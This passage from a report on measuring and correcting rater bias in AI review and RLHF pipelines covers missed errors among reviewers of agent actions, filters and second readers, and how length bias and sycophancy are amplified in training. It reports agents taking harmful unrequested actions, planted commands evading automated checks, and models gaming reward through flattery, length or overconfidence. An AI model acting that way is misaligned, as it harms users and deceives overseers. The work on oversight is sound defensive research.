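Changing behaviour also takes a lot of seeding. Becker and colleagues' first experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In a queue of 10,000 items with 100 bad ones, a developer would need 1,000 seeded errors to reach even 10%. To test whether such an effort is worthwhile, Chen and Howe compared having two people search every image with having one person search every image and spend the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, and Chen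 and Howe advised against a clinical trial. They tested only seven pairs of searchers in each experiment, so they could have missed a modest gain. Where a miss is very harmful, a lower threshold for reporting a target may be worth having anyway.

Measuring how much reviewers miss takes far fewer seeded errors, as Evans and colleagues showed with mammograms. If the seeded error is an agent's action, developers must ensure that it can't run. They should also be wary of confirming each correct approval, because feedback on every item raises reviewers' threshold for flagging an error. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on seeded items. Rewards may also help. In Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent's *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, though rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

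### Fewer requests, breaks and second readers

Filtering the queue before people review it makes bad items less rare among those they see. Suppose an automated filter flags 90% of the bad items in the queue of 10,000 and 5% of the harmless ones. A person then sees 585 items, of which 15% are bad. With a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral threshold, that person catches 76 bad items and raises 79 false alarms. On the full queue, they would catch 84 bad items and raise 1,571 false alarms. This assumes that the bad items the filter catches are no easier or harder for a person to spot than the rest. The filter misses ten bad items, so someone still has to check a random sample of what it passed.

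The best evidence for such filters again comes from Anthropic, whose automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands, a rate that did not fall as sessions grew longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves. These approval requests should be few enough for a person to read properly.

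The case for shorter shifts depends on who sets the pace. When the system sets it, as in Mackworth's experiment, breaks help. In one laboratory study, 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. When reviewers set their own pace, the mammography results do not support a limit of 20 or 30 minutes, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions of whatever length the expert chooses. An agent usually waits for approval, so its user can set the pace, but a user in the middle of a project wants the agent to continue and may not behave like either group.

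Adding a second reviewer can catch as many bad items as lowering the threshold, with fewer false alarms, if the two reviewers make independent errors. If two reviewers each have a threshold of 2 and an objection from either counts, they catch 75 of the 100 bad items and raise 445 false alarms. A single reviewer who lowered the threshold enough to catch 75 would raise about 915 false alarms. In practice, reviewers often miss the same things, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a second reviewer reduces the low-prevalence effect. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a person read mammograms after an AI system had read them. Of the 45 cancers the person missed, the AI had also missed 32, and the person had dismissed the AI's correct warning on the other 13.

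Anthropic's test shows a similar overlap. The automated check let 116 planted commands through, and the testers stopped six of these (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the commands. A second reader who sees the same request in the same form is therefore likely to catch little that the first missed. It may be better to show the second reader something different, such as the files the command would change, and to leave out the agent's description of the command.

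## Measuring and correcting bias in a review pipeline

Each defence described so far targets one bias, and few developers have the resources for all of them. To choose among them, a developer needs to know how strongly each bias affects verdicts in their system and whether the effect will reach the trained model. A short equation helps with both questions when people choose between two answers.

### Adding bias to the Bradley-Terry model

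The formula given earlier for turning the gap between two scores into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In its basic form, raters respond only to quality and otherwise make random errors. Two extra terms allow for a preference for one position and a preference for some feature of the text, such as length:

P(A chosen) = σ(β(rA − rB) + γs + δ(xA − xB))

| Symbol | Meaning |
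|---|---|
| σ | The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability; σ(0) is 50% |
| rA, rB | The quality of answers A and B |
| β | How consistently raters choose the better answer; at zero, quality makes no difference |
| s | +1 if A comes first, −1 if it comes second |
| γ | The strength of the preference for the first position (negative if raters prefer the second) |
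| xA, xB | The amount of the feature in each answer, for example its length in hundreds of words |
| δ | The advantage that one extra unit of the feature gives an answer of the same quality |

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in AI answers, credits the position term to Davidson and Beaver (1977) and combines it with a term for ties.

If γ is 0.4 and the two answers are equally good and equally long, the first one wins σ(0.4) = 60% of the time. A developer who collects about 200 such comparisons has an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Weaker biases take far more comparisons to detect, nearly 20,000 if the first answer wins 51% of the time.

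The answers don't have to be equally good if their order is random, because the better one will come first about half the time. But close pairs make the best test, because the bias changes fewer outcomes when one answer is clearly better. If the better answer in every pair would win 88% of the time on quality alone, the same γ gives the first answer only 54% of the wins, and the developer needs about 1,100 comparisons to detect the bias. All these figures assume independent judgments, so the developer needs more comparisons if a few raters each label hundreds of pairs.

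Counterbalancing, which here means putting each answer first half the time, largely removes the effect of γ. If the two answers are equally good, the 60% and 40% win rates average to exactly 50%. If A is better and would win 62.2% of the time on quality alone, it wins 71.1% of the time when it comes first and 52.5% when it comes second. The average, 61.8%, still correctly favors A and is only slightly closer to 50% than it should be.

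The cancellation can be exact when an AI judge reports probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that position bias makes a judge's probabilities for the two orders inconsistent, and that developers should correct this before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. They can do this by converting each probability p to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. In the example, 71.1% and 52.5% become 0.9 and 0.1. Half their difference is γ (0.4), and their average is the real gap between the answers (0.5).

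### Why a length bias does more damage than a position bias

Now suppose that A and B are equally good, but A has 100 extra words that add nothing, and δ is 0.2 per 100 words. A wins 55% of the time if position has no effect. This is a weaker bias than the 60% for position, but counterbalancing doesn't remove it, because A has the extra words in both positions. With both biases present, A wins 65% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, which still averages 55%.

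A reward model normally scores one answer at a time, so it has no information about position. If the developer shuffled the pairs, γ only adds noise to its training data. If one model's answers always came first, the reward model could learn to score that model's style higher. Length is visible in the text, so the reward model learns to score the longer answer 0.2 higher. In the ideal case from the section on rater state, with a penalty strength λ of 0.1, the last stage of training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A language model that was equally likely to write either answer would then write the longer one 88% of the time.

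In this example, the smaller bias dominates the finished model's behaviour, while the larger one has almost no effect. Developers should therefore rank biases partly by whether they depend on the layout of the rating task or the content of the answer.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this for sycophancy, again for ideal training. For a given prompt, sycophantic answers become more common exactly when their average value of e^(r/λ), where r is the reward score, is higher than that of the other answers. When training is gentle, this reduces to whether sycophantic answers have a higher average score. When training is strong, a few sycophantic answers with extremely high scores can be enough to make sycophancy more common.

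They also showed that the gap in average scores is produced by the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer, taken across pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. This can differ from a count of wins. If raters narrowly prefer the agreeing answer (55% to 45%) in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.28. The reward model will then score agreement lower on average, although raters favoured it in most pairs.

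Shapira and colleagues tested how often existing reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As N rose, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A developer can therefore use the scores to predict, before a full training run, whether sycophancy will rise or fall.

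### Is it bias or quality?

Measuring δ is harder than measuring γ. If every answer has its own unknown quality, quality and length explain a long answer's wins equally well. Public ranking sites, often called arenas, get around this by giving each AI model a single strength for all its answers, then checking whether its longer answers win more often than its shorter ones.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how wordiness affects users' votes between AI agents' reports. Users submitted a dataset and a question, then compared two reports in random order without knowing which models had written them. Across 2,038 votes, the wordier report won 68% of the time, partly because stronger models wrote more. After adjustment for which models had written the reports, a report one standard deviation wordier than one from an equally strong model would win about 56% of the time. When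 the analysis also held eight other features constant, including the numbers of figures and tables, the estimate fell to 45%, with a margin of error that included 50%. More figures still helped in that analysis, with a win rate of about 63%.

The measured preference for wordy reports is therefore strong, weak or absent, depending on what else is in the equation. The votes also don't show that a preference for figures is a bias, since a good chart makes a report more useful. Sun and colleagues looked for cases in which presentation and accuracy conflicted. In 37 of 500 pairs, three AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 41% of these pairs, and the AI judges did so in 68% to 78%. The comparison favours the judges, because they had decided which report was more correct. With so few pairs, the true rate for people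 could also be between about 25% and 56%.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed a much larger dataset of 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The answer in position A won 49.94% of the time, although this may partly reflect how the organisers assembled the dataset, but features of the text did predict votes. With the other measured features held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, and the same increase in vocabulary variety raised them by 17%. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, these effects would produce win rates of about 53% and 54%. Length overlapped so much with formatting that its separate effect is hard to interpret.

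Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that it measured capability better. A longer or better organised answer may really be better, and the adjustment removes that advantage too. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which is sensible for a leaderboard, but a developer who trains on the data has to choose one.

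The only way to settle the question is an experiment that changes the feature but not the quality, such as the padded answers suggested earlier. It may also reveal a bias opposite to the one expected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems. A model from AllenAI scored the correct answer above an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% when it was verbose. Correcting for length raised the verbose figure to 76% and hardly changed the concise one. An older model, DeBERTa, had the opposite problem, scoring 50% when the correct answer was concise and 84% when it was verbose. The same correction brought it to about 46% in both cases. DeBERTa had done well on verbose answers only because its scores favored length, so no correction for length could make it a good judge.

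### When removing one bias feeds another

A developer who has estimated δ can subtract δx from the reward model's scores, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, warn that training may then exploit some other feature that raters or the reward model wrongly favour. They trained a small Llama model with a penalty on every token (a word or part of a word) in its answers. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so an evaluation that relied on multiple-choice questions would not have detected the drop in accuracy.

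The same training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the change. However, Lamparth and colleagues chose the penalty's size in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model overvalued length. The experiment therefore shows the danger of an uncalibrated length penalty more clearly than that of a calibrated one.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score calculated only on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because training produces new kinds of answers that the test set may not contain. Of 30 published methods for correcting such biases, none came with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend testing each correction on answers selected by best-of-N or written after a short training run, starting from at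 least two different language models. The developer should then check those answers for length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

### Giving suspicious comparisons less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, correct the individual comparison instead of the feature. They leave out γ and δ, and reduce β for comparisons in which the rater's choice looks biased. An AI judge reads the prompt and both answers and estimates the probability, D, that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

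β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. On their larger dataset, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which makes the formula almost an on-off switch. A comparison with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

Early in training, a comparison's influence on the reward model is proportional to its β. If three raters make the biased choice with D = 0.5 and one makes the correct choice with D = 0.3, the correct choice has nearly seven times as much influence as the three biased choices combined. Using the same β for every comparison would mostly rescale the scores without changing which answer scores higher.

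Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions that psychologists and AI researchers had designed to trigger known biases. The team turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the one the bias would favour. They used simulated raters instead of people, labelling the biased answer as better three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model with seven billion parameters.

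On the larger set, with 2,900 test questions, the resulting model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model. Models trained with a fixed β scored about 2% because they had learned the biased answers almost perfectly. When biased labels outnumbered correct ones five to one, the method scored 53.5%. These are large gains over ordinary training, but guessing between two options would score 50%. On the smaller set, which had only 21 test questions, the method also beat a fixed β, but its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

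The method's benefit depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model's score was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four kinds on which the judge's accuracy was close to chance, it was at most one point higher. Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's estimates and found that the weights still did more good than harm when its accuracy was as low as 57%. They calculated this from the weights, without training new models.

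A judge that shares the raters' bias will be wrong in a consistent direction, which is a harder test than random errors. If it gave the three biased choices a D of 0.3 and the correct one a D of 0.5, the biased side's advantage in the example would grow from 3 to 1 to about 60 to 1. The judge in the experiment was similarly wrong in a consistent direction about some kinds of bias. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to identify these and reverse the judge's estimates for them.

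A developer can do the same only with examples whose correct answer is known. For ordinary preferences, such as a choice between two pieces of advice, there may be no correct answer. AI judges also often favour long and confident answers as much as people do, so the shared bias is most likely where it would matter. It is also unclear whether the judge detected bias or only recognised the wrong answer. If it only recognised the wrong answer, the developer could train on the judge's own choices, an obvious alternative that Horter and colleagues did not test. For now, the method is worth trying on questions with known answers, but it is a poor choice for removing a preference for length or flattery.

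### Warnings, training, pay and more raters

Other remedies try to make the raters themselves less biased. Warnings are the easiest to add, but they have a poor record, as the evidence on anchoring and repeated claims showed. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* quotes Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, who called awareness the best protection against psychological traps, and others who argued that people may not recognise their own fallibility until they are confronted with it. A warning can work if it identifies the specific statement or answer that is wrong, but the developer then has to know the answer already.

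Training does somewhat better. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.26, which means a randomly chosen trained student would show less bias than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of flaws in their methods, and it is uncertain whether the benefit extends beyond the tasks students practised.

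Bishop and Feltz report a much larger effect. In a field experiment with 397 undergraduates, a critical thinking class reduced four biases by more than d = 0.80 compared with other philosophy classes, and the benefit lasted at least 16 months. Students usually choose their own courses, so the groups may already have differed. The four biases, which include honouring sunk costs and mistaking correlation for causation, are also reasoning errors that a class can explain, while a preference for confident prose may be harder to correct through teaching. A developer who trains raters should test them afterwards on real items, including ones the training didn't cover.

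Paying people for accuracy has had one unusually strong test, *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023). Some of the 1,236 students in Nairobi who took part could earn a bonus of $130, more than a typical month's income, and others could earn $1.30. The high-bonus students spent about 40% longer on the questions, but in five of the six tasks, including anchoring, the two groups' error rates were statistically indistinguishable. In the sixth task, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, the extra effort helped a little. Even with the high bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the tasks.

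Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers to predict the results. On average, the researchers expected the high bonus to improve performance by 25%. *Reducing the causal illusion*, an experiment on people who wrongly believe that a treatment works, also found no conclusive benefit from payment. The earlier experiment with loan officers suggests that pay can still be worthwhile where raters aren't trying, but extra effort doesn't help people who use the wrong method.

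Averaging independent judgments reduces bias only when different raters lean in different directions. If they share a bias, the typical error of an average is

√(bias² + scatter²/n)

for n independent raters. In the first section's example, the shared bias was 5 points and the scatter 15. With 25 raters, the typical error is 5.8 points. Quadrupling the number of raters reduces it to 5.2, whereas halving the bias with the original 25 reduces it to 3.9. A developer with enough raters to smooth out the scatter should therefore spend the next dollar on finding the bias.

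Structured scoring, in which raters judge accuracy, completeness and other qualities separately, can show why raters prefer a response, though it has the limits described in the section on source and style. In DSArena, users could tick reasons for their votes, and Sun and colleagues ranked the models separately using the votes for each reason. Claude Opus 5 ranked first overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first among votes that users attributed to accuracy. A developer who wants an accurate model could use that difference, though users may have ticked "more accurate" just to justify a report they had already chosen.

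### A short audit

The equation applies to choices between two answers. For reviewers who accept or reject single items, seeded errors provide the equivalent measurement, and repeated items show how consistent each reviewer is.

A developer can usually begin the audit with existing data. If the system showed answers in random order and recorded that order, the developer can count how often the first answer won.

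Testing whether a feature of the text, such as length, biases raters requires new judgments. A developer needs about 780 comparisons to detect a bias that makes raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. At $5 each, within the range Lambert gives for human preferences, these cost about $3,900. In the simplest design, raters choose between an answer and a padded version of it, but they may notice the padding and guess the purpose. The developer can avoid this by pairing each version with the same third answer and showing the two pairs to different raters, but that takes about 3,100 comparisons. With an AI judge, even this larger test would cost around $30, at Lambert's figure of under a cent per judgment.

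Whether a test is worth its cost depends on the harm it could prevent. Lambert describes a preference data contract of about $500,000 as small. Suppose a bias would waste a fifth of that data, a loss of $100,000, and correcting it would take another 4,000 labels at $5 each, or $20,000. The test costs $4,000, finds a real bias 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The table shows the average cost of each policy, assuming the correction works completely.

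| Chance that the bias is real | Do nothing | Correct without testing | Test, then correct if the test finds a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $20,000 | $5,350 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $20,000 | $22,500 |

Testing is the cheapest policy only in the middle row. When a bias is very unlikely, the test costs more than the harm it would prevent on average. When the bias is as likely as not, correcting it without testing is slightly cheaper, because the test would miss one real bias in five. The replication record helps estimate the first column, though a bias that replicated in the laboratory may still be absent from a particular rating task. If the bias could make a widely used model deceptive or unsafe, the harm will be much greater than the price of the data, and a larger, more sensitive test is easily worth its cost.

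After any correction to the reward model, the developer should examine the answers it now selects, as Lamparth and colleagues advise. A language model can write 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and the developer can compare the answers that the original and corrected reward models score highest. If the corrected model's top answers are shorter but more flattering, or less accurate on questions with known answers, the developer should not train on its scores.
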